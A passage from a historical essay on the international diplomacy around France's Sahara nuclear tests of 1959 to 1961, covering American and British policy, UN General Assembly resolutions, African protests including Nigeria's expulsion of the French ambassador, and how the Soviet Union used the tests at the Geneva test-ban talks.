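De Gaulle and Eisenhower met in Paris early the next month. According to a panel by the National Museum of the United States Army (2019), Eisenhower afterwards told his interpreter, Vernon Walters, that de Gaulle was "not entirely wrong" about the French nuclear programme and that he wished he could help. The remark is second-hand, but it fits what Eisenhower told his advisers in August.

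In public the administration avoided the subject. In November 1959 the General Assembly asked France not to test in the Sahara, and the United States voted against the resolution. Eisenhower's staff expected a reporter to ask whether he would now use his influence with France in support of the resolution. Their draft answer, in ICAAD's *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959), was that the United States could best fulfil the Assembly's wishes by working for success at Geneva. The answer added that an agreement among the three powers, "with provision for adherence by other states", would do most to meet the aims of the Assembly's resolutions on testing.

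This answer did not deal with the explosion planned for early 1960, and it amounted to saying that Eisenhower would not intervene. A finished treaty would have strengthened the moral case against French testing, but the Geneva treaty was nowhere near ready and France was only months from its test. Moch had also already told the United Nations that France would not accept a test ban without nuclear disarmament.

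The State Department worried about opinion in Africa and Asia, where governments saw the tests as part of French colonial rule. The same concern arose in the August debate about Algeria, when Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned that full support for France would weaken the American position across the Muslim world, from Libya to Pakistan, and that the United States could lose the use of bases there. Eisenhower agreed that the United States could not side with a colonial power in Algeria. He was therefore prepared to disappoint France over a war in which it had an army of 16 divisions, but his administration voted with France on the tests.

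When Bleue exploded on 13 February 1960, the State Department issued a one-sentence statement that the explosion was "not unexpected", because France had announced that it intended "independently" to design, build and explode a device. The statement contained no congratulations or criticism. The department may have included the word "independently" to make clear that the United States had not helped, which was true and useful to state.

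African diplomats lobbied the U.S. government directly. On 21 April 1960, the day before de Gaulle arrived on a state visit, the heads of the African missions met Dillon to discuss Algeria and the Sahara tests. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, they left a memorandum asking Eisenhower to use his good offices with France to bring about a settlement of the Algerian war. His administration had just instructed its Paris embassy to open talks on nuclear training for French forces.

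### Macmillan between Geneva and Europe

Macmillan had stronger reasons than Eisenhower to want the French to stop. He faced a loud anti-nuclear movement at home and had made a test ban a main aim of his foreign policy. Yet the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll (2009) finds in *Explosive Challenge* that Britain and the United States both treated France sympathetically in the months before the first test.

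O'Driscoll describes the diplomacy as a set of triangles, in which each government had to manage France and a third party at once. Macmillan hoped to take Britain into the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, but France could block its entry. He also wanted a summit of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France to ease the Cold War, and he needed de Gaulle to attend. The United States had reason to keep its distance from the tests because of Soviet propaganda among the new African and Asian states, but it was more concerned about alienating France, a key member of NATO.

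Macmillan wanted a summit to improve relations with Moscow, partly so that the Geneva conference could succeed in ending testing. He might have lost the summit if he had attacked the French test, but tolerating it left the Soviet Union with a grievance to raise against the West. The European motive is less certain for the early period, because Britain applied to join the Community only in the summer of 1961. It probably mattered more by the time of the last French tests than it had before the first.

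Members of Parliament pressed Macmillan about French nuclear testing on 26 January 1961, a month after Gerboise Rouge and shortly before he visited de Gaulle at Rambouillet, near Paris. According to the UK Parliament's record, Labour members Denis Healey and Reginald Prentice asked whether he would propose that France join the moratorium. Fenner Brockway asked him to raise the fears of British territories in Africa about fallout. Macmillan answered that the talks would be confidential.

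Prentice then argued that French tests could undermine any success at Geneva, especially if other countries followed France's example. If France stopped, he said, there was at least a chance that nobody would test again. Macmillan agreed that the situation was critical, but he had "a certain sympathy" with the view that the three countries that had tested most should agree among themselves before they tried to "lecture everybody else".

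He had a point, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded hundreds of devices and France had exploded three. Britain had only just stopped testing and was badly placed to tell France that a fourth explosion was intolerable. But France had not promised to follow if the three agreed on a treaty. Its condition was nuclear disarmament, so a treaty would have improved Macmillan's moral position without necessarily changing French policy. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, made the more modest suggestion that Macmillan keep de Gaulle informed about the negotiations and express the hope that France would join in due course. Macmillan thanked him without committing himself.

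Britain had little to offer de Gaulle, because since 1958 its weapons work had drawn on American secrets that it could not pass on without American consent. Macmillan liked the idea that nuclear help might soften de Gaulle's attitude to Britain in Europe, and he raised it with the new American president in the spring of 1961.

### Kennedy's talks with de Gaulle

Kennedy was more opposed than Eisenhower to the spread of nuclear weapons, even among allies. On 6 May 1961 he sent Macmillan his doubts about helping the French programme. According to the Wilson Center's summary of *State Department Telegram 5245 to US Embassy United Kingdom* (1961), he feared that help would shake NATO, mark a "major reversal" of American opposition to new nuclear powers, and make West Germany keener to have nuclear weapons.

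Kennedy's fear about Germany made a special arrangement for France harder than it looked. Britain was already an exception, and a second would have implied that any large ally could earn American help by pressing ahead alone. The Soviet Union was especially afraid of a German bomb.

At the end of May, Kennedy visited Paris on his way to meet Khrushchev in Vienna. France had carried out its fourth test five weeks before, and the Soviet government had warned that French testing might lead it to resume its own. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on NATO records a long discussion of nuclear weapons between Kennedy and de Gaulle. De Gaulle doubted that the United States would use them to defend Europe if its own territory was not at risk. Kennedy told him that he regarded the defence of Europe and of the United States as the same thing.

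Kennedy treated the French bomb as settled. He observed to de Gaulle that France seemed to have decided to acquire its own nuclear force, then turned to how the alliance could reassure members that had none. He asked why Germans should trust France to risk a nuclear war for Germany if the French doubted that Americans would risk one for France. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine was narrower than the Atlantic. He also said that he was not asking the United States for atomic weapons or help in developing them, because no country would give such weapons to another.

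The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on their closing session records Kennedy promising de Gaulle that the United States would consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, unless an attack was so close that American survival was at stake. Eisenhower had made the same promise to Britain, and de Gaulle had long sought it for France. Kennedy also agreed to improve consultation among the three Western powers, and de Gaulle spoke of a "modest" French nuclear force to come.

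Neither memorandum, as released, mentions the French tests or the moratorium. Kennedy may have raised them in a withheld passage or at another meeting, but on this evidence he gave France a share in nuclear consultation without asking for any concession on testing.

Five weeks later the French position had not softened. On 6 July the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, sent his ambassador in Washington instructions on disarmament. According to a summary of the *Telegram from Maurice Couve de Murville to Hervé Alphand* (1961), France could not consider a test ban without decisive steps to convert existing nuclear stocks to peaceful uses. Three weeks later, the two governments signed the training agreement.

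### Whether the allies received French test data

The United States collected its own information on the French tests. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, published more than 30 American documents on the subject. American agencies intercepted French communications, recorded the tremors from explosions and gathered radioactive debris, which can reveal what a bomb was made of. Twelve days after Bleue, a CIA weekly reported on the three devices expected to complete the series.

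Richelson's list of methods covers several decades and includes satellites and ships that monitored the later French tests in the Pacific, so it does not show which instruments recorded the four explosions at Reggane, or how well. American coverage of Algeria had gaps. In August 1961 State Department officials considered an Air Force request for three detection stations closer to the test site, in time for underground tests expected to begin that October. They ruled out Mali and Niger as sites and thought Libya possible.

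These efforts suggest that France was not keeping Washington well informed. An intelligence brief of 13 May 1959, described in the Wilson Center's *Disarmament Negotiations* (1959), suggests the same. In it, State Department analysts doubted that France had chosen a specific test site, although it had chosen Reggane two years earlier. The evidence is indirect, since governments also spy on allies who share information with them.

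No document in Richelson's collection or the hearing record shows that France gave its test results to the United States during the moratorium. The Soviet government alleged that NATO countries pooled them. Khrushchev also claimed that the United States had helped France with its tests, and the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, raised this claim with the AEC at the September hearing. Commissioner John Graham denied that the United States had ever helped France design, develop, make or test nuclear weapons.

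Graham's denial was sweeping, but French observers had attended the American tests at Bikini in 1946 and French officers had visited Nevada, so France had learned something from American testing. According to the same brief of May 1959, France was also trying to obtain equipment from American firms for measuring a nuclear explosion. It is unclear whether it succeeded. These facts do not contradict Graham if "help" means a deliberate government programme of assistance, and no evidence of such a programme in these years has come to light.

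His answer also did not address whether the United States had received French results, which nobody at the hearing asked. The July agreement was reciprocal, and France could probably have used it to pass on some findings about the effects of nuclear explosions, since those bear on defence against them. But the agreement was not yet in force, and it did not cover weapon design. An earlier informal exchange is possible but undocumented.

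There is even less evidence for Britain. British officials may have monitored the explosions themselves or seen American findings, but neither Richelson's documents nor the hearing shows that they received results from France.

Even a full exchange of information would have been a poor substitute for American or British testing. The French were testing an early plutonium bomb of a kind that both allies had mastered years before. Measurements of blast and fallout might have been of some use, but they could not have shown American designers whether a new American warhead worked.

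### The allies' leverage and its price

The United States had forced France to withdraw from Suez in 1956. Forcing it to change its nuclear plans as well risked confirming de Gaulle's belief that France could not rely on its allies.

The United States still supplied military aid that France wanted. At the August 1959 meeting, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed a figure of $111 million for modern weapons and equipment in the fiscal year that had ended in June. They tentatively agreed that France should normally pay for its equipment, because American reserves were falling and French reserves were growing. They could have made further aid conditional on a delay in testing, but did not. Ending aid altogether would have hurt French forces that NATO relied on, and the loss would have mattered less each year as France grew richer.

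American uranium gave Washington another source of leverage over France. The 1959 agreement supplied fuel for the French submarine project. In April 1960, Francis Perrin, head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, told his American counterpart, John McCone, that he would soon need at least two more 50-kilogram charges of enriched uranium for a research reactor, according to the U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. Refusing would have slowed French reactor work but would not have prevented an explosion at Reggane, because France made its own plutonium. A refusal might also have pushed France to develop its own enrichment sooner, leaving Washington with less influence later.

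The allies could have offered France a proven weapon design as a reward for not testing. This would have reduced its need to test, though de Gaulle would hardly have trusted a deterrent he could not test himself. Congress would have refused, and Kennedy thought the effect on Germany too dangerous. The offer would also have supported the Soviet claim that the Western powers were working together. Kennedy came closer to such an offer in 1963, when he was ready to take account of France's needs if it joined a test ban.

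Open criticism would have cost less money but carried more political risk. De Gaulle had backed Eisenhower firmly at the failed summit of May 1960, and in 1961 he supported a hard line over Berlin. Alexis Johnson cited both when he recommended the July agreement to Congress. A quarrel over the Sahara would have put that support at risk when Kennedy expected a confrontation with Khrushchev. Macmillan would have risked British entry into the European Economic Community, which de Gaulle still vetoed in 1963.

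None of this pressure would probably have made de Gaulle give up the bomb. A delay was a more realistic aim. Corea had asked France only to let the Geneva conference finish, and the allies could have asked for the same in return for aid, uranium or consultation. But the talks had no end date. De Gaulle might have accepted a delay of a few months, but he would hardly have waited for an agreement meant to stop him.

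Washington lost goodwill in Paris by withholding help. In March 1962, Acting Secretary of State Ball wrote in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* that relations with the French on nuclear questions were "at a very low ebb", and told the ambassador that Kennedy wanted to avoid further discussion of them. The United States refused to help until President Richard Nixon secretly reversed the policy, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. By then France had tested a hydrogen bomb without American assistance.

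## Attempts at the United Nations and in Africa to stop the tests

France's main allies would not press it to stop testing, so most of the pressure came from African and Asian governments, which had less leverage over it. They could win a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly could only make recommendations. African governments and activists also organized boycotts, froze French assets and set out for the test site, and Nigeria expelled the French ambassador.

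The protests began well before the first explosion. On 3 July 1959 Ghana's leader, Kwame Nkrumah, formally asked France to abandon its plans and claimed to speak for all Africans. Later that month UN officials drafted a note on the West African protests for Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, who was about to visit Paris. Their *Memorandum for the Secretary-General* (1959) does not make clear whether he raised the matter there.

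France gathered African support of its own. A few days after Nkrumah's appeal, leaders from French-speaking Africa met in Madagascar as members of the French Community, the association that had replaced France's African empire. According to the historian Mayoux's *Britain's Safety Arguments* (2024), they accused Ghana of meddling and argued that a French bomb would also be theirs. Some of this support was shallow. In August the governing party of French Sudan, now Mali, came out against the tests. In September its leader, Modibo Keita, disputed what the French armed forces minister had told the Community about Saharan winds, and several other leaders asked only that France avoid publicity. Still, the support France did receive meant that Nkrumah could no longer claim to speak for a united continent.

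### The debate of November 1959

Morocco took its complaint to the General Assembly, where the First Committee, which handles disarmament, debated it in November 1959. The Moroccan delegate, Benhima, limited his case to geography and fallout. According to the Italian delegate, he acknowledged France's right to develop nuclear weapons. Jordan's delegate added that Moroccan soldiers were stationed only 300 kilometres from the testing ground. Morocco also had a territorial interest in the area, since it claimed part of the Algerian Sahara.

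Moch defended the test for France, arguing that it would endanger nobody, that its fallout would be tiny compared with the radioactivity already in the atmosphere, and that France could not go without modern weapons while others had them. He expected France's African friends to return once they saw that their fears were groundless. Yet in October 1958 he had privately written to his foreign minister of his "deep conviction that we cannot conduct tests on this continent", as Mayoux found in the French diplomatic archives.

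Sudan's delegate, Adeel, disputed France's claim that the tests would be safe. The French said the nearest populated centre was 1,000 kilometres away, which implied an empty circle 2,000 kilometres across in a region with nomads and caravan routes. He also asked why France needed to test its bomb if it already knew the effects. This objection was partly weak, because designers can set an upper limit on a bomb's yield without knowing the exact figure. But they could not control the wind, and Moch's own account assumed a light wind.

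Adeel also argued on legal grounds that Algerians were contesting France's title to the Sahara by force, and that no state could use its territory in ways that harmed its neighbours. He said the three nuclear powers had tested only on their own territory or with the consent of the local government. The American tests in the Marshall Islands did not fit his description well, because the United States administered the islands on behalf of the United Nations.

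Other delegates were more concerned with what the test would mean to Africans. Burma's delegate, U Thant, who became UN Secretary-General two years later, told the committee that Asians and Africans saw the atomic bomb as the white man's instrument of terror, because whites had used it in war only against non-whites. France wanted equality with the three nuclear powers, and Moch had complained that it suffered discrimination by being outside their group. Lebanon's delegate, Hakim, replied that this put France on an equal footing with the 78 other members that had no bomb.

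Twenty-two African and Asian countries sponsored a draft resolution asking France not to test. Italy and Britain, later joined by Peru, offered a milder text. Under this text, the Assembly would express hope that France would join a future arrangement to end testing, and would ask France to take account of the views expressed in the debate. Italy's delegate, Ortona, argued that the committee should consider only whether the test threatened health, and said that French officials had satisfied his government on this point.

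Ecuador's delegate, Correa, objected that the milder text endorsed France's right to test until it joined some future agreement. This contradicted the Assembly's appeal of the previous year for the nuclear powers to stop testing while they negotiated. Hakim pointed out that the hope of France joining was empty, since de Gaulle had just made clear that it would not. The request to France was equally weak, because Ormsby-Gore, for Britain, had explained that it covered all views expressed in the debate, so France could have complied by taking account of its own supporters' views. According to Mayoux, the British knew that their text would attract few votes and used it as a tactic, and Macmillan had hoped to abstain.

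As a compromise, five Latin American countries proposed amendments expressing the hope that France would reconsider. Jordan's delegate thought these too weak because they left the decision to France. According to the United Nations record of 12 November, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked France to test underground if it had to test at all. Apart from the choice of site, his main objection was that France would test above ground.

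Britain and Belgium complained that the Assembly had never before singled out one country in this way. Corea, speaking for Ceylon, answered that earlier appeals had named no country because everyone knew which countries were testing. France was now the only country planning a test, so leaving out its name would have changed nothing.

The debate was bitter at times. Ismail Touré of Guinea accused Moch of bringing two African "puppets" to New York in his luggage, according to the news report *Sahara A-Test In Spite Of U.N. Vote* (1959). The charge had some basis, since French officials, with British encouragement, had been looking for a black spokesman to defend the tests publicly.

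On 20 November the full Assembly adopted resolution 1379 (XIV), expressing grave concern over France's intention to conduct nuclear tests and requesting France to refrain from them. The resolution set no penalty. The United Nations roll call shows 51 votes in favour, 16 against and 15 abstentions. Of the three powers observing the moratorium, the Soviet Union voted for the resolution, and the United States and Britain voted against it.

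Nine of the ten African members voted for the resolution, and South Africa voted against it. Four of France's NATO allies (Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway) also supported it. Argentina abstained, having said it would support the African-Asian text only with the Latin American amendments.

The next day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on suspending nuclear tests. It passed by 60 votes to 1, with 20 abstentions, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests* (1959). The resolution that named France had only nine fewer supporters but fifteen more opponents, most of them France's allies or friends.

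France set off Bleue twelve weeks later. African and Asian governments then asked for a special session of the Assembly, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their request among the session documents. The governments needed signatures from 42 members, a majority, by 15 April 1960, but the special session never took place.

### Ghana's freeze and the journey to Reggane

In December 1959 an international team of activists set out from Ghana for the test site at Reggane to try to stop the first test. The team had the support of Nkrumah's government, and its members included Ghanaians, the British clergyman Michael Scott and the American civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin. French authorities stopped them soon after they crossed into Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, more than 1,500 kilometres short of the site. Further attempts also failed. The team won publicity but could not delay the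 test, because it had to cross territory under French control to reach the site. Upper Volta's leader, Maurice Yaméogo, had spoken in favour of the tests.

After the first explosion, in February 1960, Morocco recalled its ambassador from Paris and declared obsolete a 1956 agreement under which it and France were to align their foreign policies. Ghana froze French assets after the same test, according to Mayoux's *Beyond the Cold War and decolonization* (2026), but The Press' *A-Tests in Sahara* (1961) places the freeze after the second test, in April, and describes it as temporary. There may have been two episodes, since Mayoux also mentions that Nkrumah considered a freeze after the second test and that British officials warned him of the risk to foreign investment.

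A freeze could inconvenience French companies in Ghana, but France had much larger interests elsewhere in Africa. It had also spent years building a nuclear weapon and had little reason to give it up to protect its business in one small country. No evidence links the freeze to any change in the French programme.

In April 1960 Nkrumah hosted a conference in Accra, which he had first planned as a response to the French tests. He then widened the agenda to include Algeria and South Africa, where police had killed black protesters at Sharpeville on 21 March. The tests became a less urgent subject, even though France had carried out its second only days before.

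### Britain's safety case and the fallout in Nigeria

Britain controlled Nigeria's foreign relations until the colony became independent on 1 October 1960. Nigerians worried that the harmattan, the winter wind from the Sahara, would bring fallout south. Scientists at the university in Ibadan warned in the press that winds could carry particles hundreds of kilometres, and women's groups, students and trade unionists protested. In September 1959 the prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, led a delegation to London to ask for action.

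British departments disagreed about what to do. The Colonial Office wanted to keep Nigeria's friendship after independence, while the Foreign Office refused to act as a "letterbox" for Nigerian complaints to Paris. They settled on giving the Nigerians scientific reassurance. Balewa's delegation received the Harwell Notes, a document named after the British atomic research centre. It concluded that the French tests would be safe and that the harmattan wind could not bring fallout to Nigeria.

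The British did not know enough to promise this. They had no details of the French device and assumed a yield of 10 to 30 kilotons, based on their own tests in Australia. The Ministry of Defence had advised that nobody could vouch for the safety of the tests. It had also warned that fallout from an explosion above 25 kilotons might endanger health in neighbouring countries.

Shortly after the visit, a French source told the British to expect a yield of about 80 kilotons. According to Mayoux, British officials did not pass this on because they thought it would lead the Nigerians to "rightly" reject the notes' conclusions. Bleue's yield was at least twice the highest figure the British had assumed. The French, meanwhile, received a copy of the notes and found the British arguments more convincing than their own.

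Britain also set up monitoring stations in Nigeria after the visit, and in February 1960 these recorded more fallout than the British had predicted. Balewa learned of this privately and decided to tell Nigerians "all the facts". A joint committee of scientists based in Britain and Nigeria then argued over how to present the findings. The British side wanted to blame unusual weather. The Nigerian side, which included only one Nigerian physicist, wanted to warn that radioactivity could build up if France kept testing.

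In private, British atomic scientists and the Ministry of Defence admitted that the amount and pattern of the fallout were surprising whatever the weather. They feared that saying so would draw attention to the British tests in Australia and raise insurance costs for the nuclear industry. The British also analysed the samples at their weapons laboratory in Aldermaston, which gave them more influence. The published report left out the risk of accumulation and concluded that the fallout was "far less than that which is likely to be dangerous".

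This conclusion may have been correct for Bleue alone, since the scientists disagreed mainly about future tests and how to explain the fallout. But the measurements disproved the claim that no fallout would reach Nigeria, and a warning that fallout could accumulate would have given African governments a scientific argument against further explosions. France's second test, Blanche, was so small that it seemed to confirm the British view that Bleue was an exception.

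### Nigeria, Ghana and the expelled ambassador

Balewa had measurements that were the best evidence against the tests, but he did not use them to press France. In 1959 he had told a British official that French fallout had never alarmed him and that he felt "politically obliged" to lead the delegation to London. The measurements changed his mind about the danger, but publishing them in full would have shown that he had been wrong to accept Britain's assurances.

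Nkrumah had already mocked Balewa for accepting them. The Ghana Times, the newspaper of Nkrumah's party, wrote that Balewa had "succumbed so easily to lollipops". Obafemi Awolowo, who led one of Nigeria's regional governments, also accused Balewa of naivety before the federal election of December 1959. Nigerian politicians often compared their country with Ghana, which had become independent first but had a much smaller population.

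Mayoux argues that this rivalry shaped Nigeria's response at least as much as opposition to the bomb or to colonial rule. When the Nigerian parliament debated the tests in April 1960, the member who moved the motion presented Nigeria as the hero Africa was looking for. His proposals for trade sanctions and asset freezes followed earlier Ghanaian ones. Balewa promised to act after independence, and Nigeria then sent 38 delegates to Nkrumah's conference, more than any other country. Nigeria's eastern region lost patience with the federal government and imposed its own ban on French goods until independence.

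France's third test, Rouge, on 27 December 1960, was the first after Nigerian independence, and trade unionists and newspapers reminded Balewa of his promise. The French ambassador, Raymond Offroy, made matters worse when Nigerian officials asked for French data on the test. He held a press conference at which he disclosed nothing specific about the test and quoted British reassurances from 1959. He also promised that nuclear explosions would bring water and riches to the Sahara.

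On 5 January 1961 Balewa gave Offroy's embassy 48 hours to leave and closed Nigeria's ports and airports to French ships and aircraft. No other African country went as far. Balewa's letter complained of the "unalloyed intransigence of the French Government".

On the same day Balewa quietly signed a defence pact that gave Britain the use of Nigerian airspace, among other rights. The pact was so unpopular that the government had banned public meetings in the capital in the weeks before. Mayoux thinks Balewa expelled Offroy partly to offset this unpopularity with a popular gesture against another colonial power. The fallout evidence fits this reading, because Balewa had done little after the much heavier fallout from Bleue, whereas the first samples after Rouge showed no marked rise in radioactivity.

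Some of the delay arose because Nigeria was still a colony in February 1960 and Balewa could not yet expel an ambassador. Many Nigerians feared the fallout and resented France's choice of an African site, and opposition politicians could not have used the tests against Balewa otherwise. His rivalry with Nkrumah therefore does not mean that public opposition was insincere.

Balewa threatened sterner measures if France tested again. His government printed an order expelling French citizens, and French families began to flee while France kept evacuation planes ready in neighbouring countries. The threat was partly a bluff. Most of the people listed for expulsion held senior banking jobs and could leave without seriously disrupting the economy. When France exploded Verte in April, Balewa consulted the neighbouring French-speaking governments instead of carrying out the expulsions.

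Nigeria's ban on French shipping also hurt Chad, Niger and Dahomey (now Benin), which sent trade through Lagos, and it cost Nigeria revenue. French officials had indicated that Verte would be their last test above ground, but the African governments that met in Monrovia in May 1961 took this as a promise to end testing on African soil. This misunderstanding gave Balewa grounds to lift the ban, and Nigeria did so, citing French assurances that there would be no more tests in the Sahara. De Gaulle, who had taken the expulsion personally, refused to restore relations even when Balewa publicly asked him to in October.

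### Effects on timing, size and method

Outside pressure did not clearly delay any of the four tests. In April 1958, before the UN debate and most of the protests, France set a period for the Bleue test, and it exploded the bomb within that period. The French armed forces minister had promised African leaders that France would fire only in ideal weather, but Mayoux finds that France broke this promise and may have hurried to test before Khrushchev's visit to Paris.

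At the end of March 1960, British officials feared that Nigerians would reveal the fallout findings at the Accra conference and that the UN special session would gather support. They decided to ask France not to hold its second test, Blanche, before 15 April, but France exploded the bomb on 1 April. The British wanted only a short pause, mainly to limit diplomatic damage.

France carried out its third test a week after another UN appeal. The voting record for the General Assembly's *Suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests* (1960) shows 83 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions on 20 December. The date of the fourth test seems to have depended on the generals' coup in Algiers.

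There is no sign that international pressure reduced the number of French tests. After Bleue, American intelligence expected three more to complete the series, and France carried out three. These were much smaller than Bleue, which reduced the fallout and may have made them easier to defend. But French designers had technical reasons to try smaller devices, and they expected Verte to yield several times more than it did.

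Diplomatic pressure was most likely to affect how France tested. French planners were looking for a site for underground tests by January 1960, two months after Aiken's appeal, and at least one official had African governments in mind. The UN debate may therefore have encouraged the move underground, but Nigeria's expulsion of Offroy came too late to have started it.

African governments may have gained at most a French assurance that Verte would be the last test above ground. This was a small concession, because the army was already preparing a new site in the Hoggar mountains. The assurance was also unreliable, because French officers planned another atmospheric test at Reggane for 1964. In February 1961, eleven weeks before Verte, Senegal's foreign minister, Doudou Thiam, had told reporters that, according to French government sources, France would carry out no more atomic tests in the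 Sahara.

The African campaign had a longer effect at the United Nations, where it moved from opposing one country's tests to keeping nuclear weapons off the continent. Nigeria co-sponsored a proposal for a nuclear-free Africa in late 1960. The proposal was less contentious than condemning France by name but still treated Africa as a political unit with its own interests. On 24 November 1961 the General Assembly adopted resolution 1652 (XVI), which called on members not to test in Africa and to treat the continent as a nuclear-free zone. A document in the International Court of Justice's Nuclear Tests case file links the resolution to the French tests in Algeria. France had begun testing underground there seventeen days before the vote and continued afterward.

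### African reactions to the Soviet return to testing

During the 1959 debate, Corea had hoped that the Soviet Union would continue to refrain from testing "despite any action by France". He warned that an agreement to end tests would become impossible if it did not. Many of the African and Asian governments that opposed the French bomb had welcomed Soviet support, including the Soviet vote for resolution 1379.

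The Soviet Union's announcement at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing embarrassed some of its recent allies. Leaders and officials from 24 non-aligned countries were gathering in Belgrade, where they had planned to denounce nuclear tests. According to Time, even the most cautious speakers criticised Moscow, though many soon began urging a summit between the Soviet Union and the West. At the United Nations, an Arab delegate told the Soviet representative that the news was shocking.

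Nigeria's Trade Union Congress had pressed Balewa to act after Rouge. Its secretary-general, Lawrence Borha, recalled that the Soviet Union had professed solidarity with Nigerians when they campaigned against the French tests, and said that its decision to resume its own "makes nonsense of her claim to be working for world peace". Time, an American magazine hostile to the Soviet government, presented his reaction as typical of African and Asian opinion. One trade unionist's reaction cannot establish that, but it shows that at least some campaigners against the French tests did not accept them as an excuse for Soviet ones.

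## How the Soviet Union used the French tests

The Soviet Union put up with the first French tests. Its published statements contain no threat to resume testing over them until May 1961, after the fourth explosion. It broke the moratorium less than four months later, although France had not tested again in the meantime. Soviet officials had at first described France mainly as a new nuclear power that made a test ban harder to reach, but by the autumn of 1961 they described it as testing on behalf of the United States and Britain.

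### Criticism without threats

In August 1959, while France was still preparing its first bomb, the Soviet party newspaper Pravda warned that a mushroom cloud over Africa would endanger millions of Africans and reduce hopes of an early end to the atomic danger, *French A-Test* reported. The Press reported that the East German government sent notes to African governments supporting their protests. Such criticism was popular in Africa and did not commit the Soviet Union to any action.

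Many in Washington had feared that a French test would give the Soviet government an excuse to resume testing, although Olivier reported that people there thought Bleue made France only "a very junior member" of the nuclear club. The test did provide an excuse, but Moscow did not use it. Soviet delegates continued to argue about inspections and control posts at Geneva, and Khrushchev went ahead with his visit to France that March.

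Khrushchev was at Rambouillet, the French presidents' country residence, when his ambassador telephoned with the news of Blanche, according to Time. The Soviet government had reportedly said that a test during his visit would make him "unhappy". The Press' *Second French Bomb Test* (1960) mentions speculation that the French were bluntly showing him that he had to treat France as an atomic power. Khrushchev told a press conference that he opposed further atomic tests by anyone, including France, which was about the least he could say without abandoning his public opposition to testing.

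### The threat of July 1960

The Soviet Union did threaten to resume testing that summer, but in response to planned American explosions. The United States intended to begin a series of underground nuclear shots in the autumn as part of Vela, a research programme to improve the detection of underground tests. A detection experiment needs a real nuclear device, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the experimenters are also learning about weapons.

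Jacobson and Stein describe how the two sides tried to solve this problem. Tsarapkin wanted Soviet scientists to take full part in the shots, see inside the devices and be able to veto the type of shot. On 12 July the Americans proposed that all three powers put outdated weapons into a common pool of devices for the experiments, and that each country could inspect the insides. Tsarapkin called this a step forward but refused to contribute a Soviet device because his country was planning no explosions.

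On 21 July, in the angriest session for more than a year, the Soviet delegate said that his country would feel free to resume testing the moment the Americans went ahead, and would in effect feel obliged to do so for its own defence. James Wadsworth, the American delegate, complained of his "arrogant tone" and replied that the United States "is not going to be threatened", according to *Russia Threatens to Resume A-Tests* (The Press, 1960). The Americans would not set up a pool alone and postponed the nuclear shots.

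Tsarapkin had warned that the Soviet government would regard the moratorium as broken if the Vela shots went ahead without proper safeguards. France had already tested twice by then, so the Soviet government evidently did not think that the French tests had broken the moratorium.

### A "division of labour"

The Soviet position hardened in the spring of 1961. The Geneva conference reopened on 21 March after a break that Kennedy had requested to review American policy. In his opening speech, Tsarapkin raised two new objections. He demanded that a three-member body run the control system instead of a single administrator, with equal rights for the three main groups of states. This arrangement became known as the "troika". He also complained about France, which had carried out its third test in December.

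Tsarapkin began with the spread of nuclear weapons, arguing that French tests were spurring on the arms race and that each new nuclear power would make a test ban harder to agree on. Jacobson and Stein think this point was almost self-evident. It also applied within the Soviet bloc, where the French bomb may have strengthened China's wish for one.

He next argued that the United States and Britain were dragging out the talks to give France time to test, in what looked like a "division of labour" among allies. As a NATO member, France could help improve weapons on their behalf while the Soviet Union kept its promise. He said this risked making a treaty pointless, but in the long passage that Jacobson and Stein reproduce, he did not threaten to resume testing.

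The slow talks did benefit France, but the Soviet Union had helped to slow them. Its delegates did not formally name a figure for yearly inspections until 26 July 1960, when they proposed three. By then France had carried out two tests. A treaty would not have bound France anyway, and Moch had ruled out joining one without nuclear disarmament.

American conduct that spring also counted against the charge of deliberate delay. Kennedy's delegate, Arthur Dean, offered to let Soviet scientists examine the devices in American research shots without asking for the same right in return. On 18 April he and his British colleague presented a complete draft treaty. On 29 May he offered to cut the yearly inspections in the Soviet Union from 20 to as few as 12, depending on the number of suspicious tremors. The Soviet side ignored these offers, which a government merely buying time for France had little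 reason to make.

### The warning of 15 May 1961

The Soviet Union at first responded unevenly to Verte, France's fourth test, on 25 April. Moscow Radio called it a blow to efforts to reach a test ban, and the government newspaper Izvestia expressed surprise that France had ignored world opinion during its own crisis. At Geneva, however, Tsarapkin did not mention the explosion. *A-Test by France* (The Press, 1961) reports that observers attributed his silence to the generals' coup in Algiers, since the French Communist Party had instructions to support de Gaulle against the rebels.

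Twenty days later, Tsarapkin said on his government's authority that if France or any other NATO power continued to test, the Soviet Union might have to resume testing, and the West would bear the whole blame for the collapse of the conference. He accused the United States and Britain of encouraging the French tests and benefiting from the results. According to The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961), both Western delegates denied that their governments had advised or helped France, or received information about its tests.

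Tsarapkin also treated French, American and British tests as one Western programme, accusing France and its allies of defying the United Nations by "systematically carrying out tests of hydrogen and atomic weapons". France had never tested a hydrogen bomb, and neither the United States nor Britain had tested a nuclear weapon since 1958.

In August 1959, the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, but it left open whether that term included France. On the same reading, Tsarapkin made clear in his warning that it did. But he was talking about future tests. If the first four French explosions had already released the Soviet Union from its promise, he would not have needed to warn about a fifth.

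In form, this was the threat of July 1960 in slightly softer words. Both times, Tsarapkin warned that explosions by a Western country could end Soviet restraint and claimed that the United States stood to gain from them. In 1960, however, the Americans could prevent this outcome by postponing their own shots, whereas in 1961 they needed France to stop, and de Gaulle was not at the conference and did not take instructions from them. The Soviet government had thus made the moratorium depend on France, which had never agreed to it.

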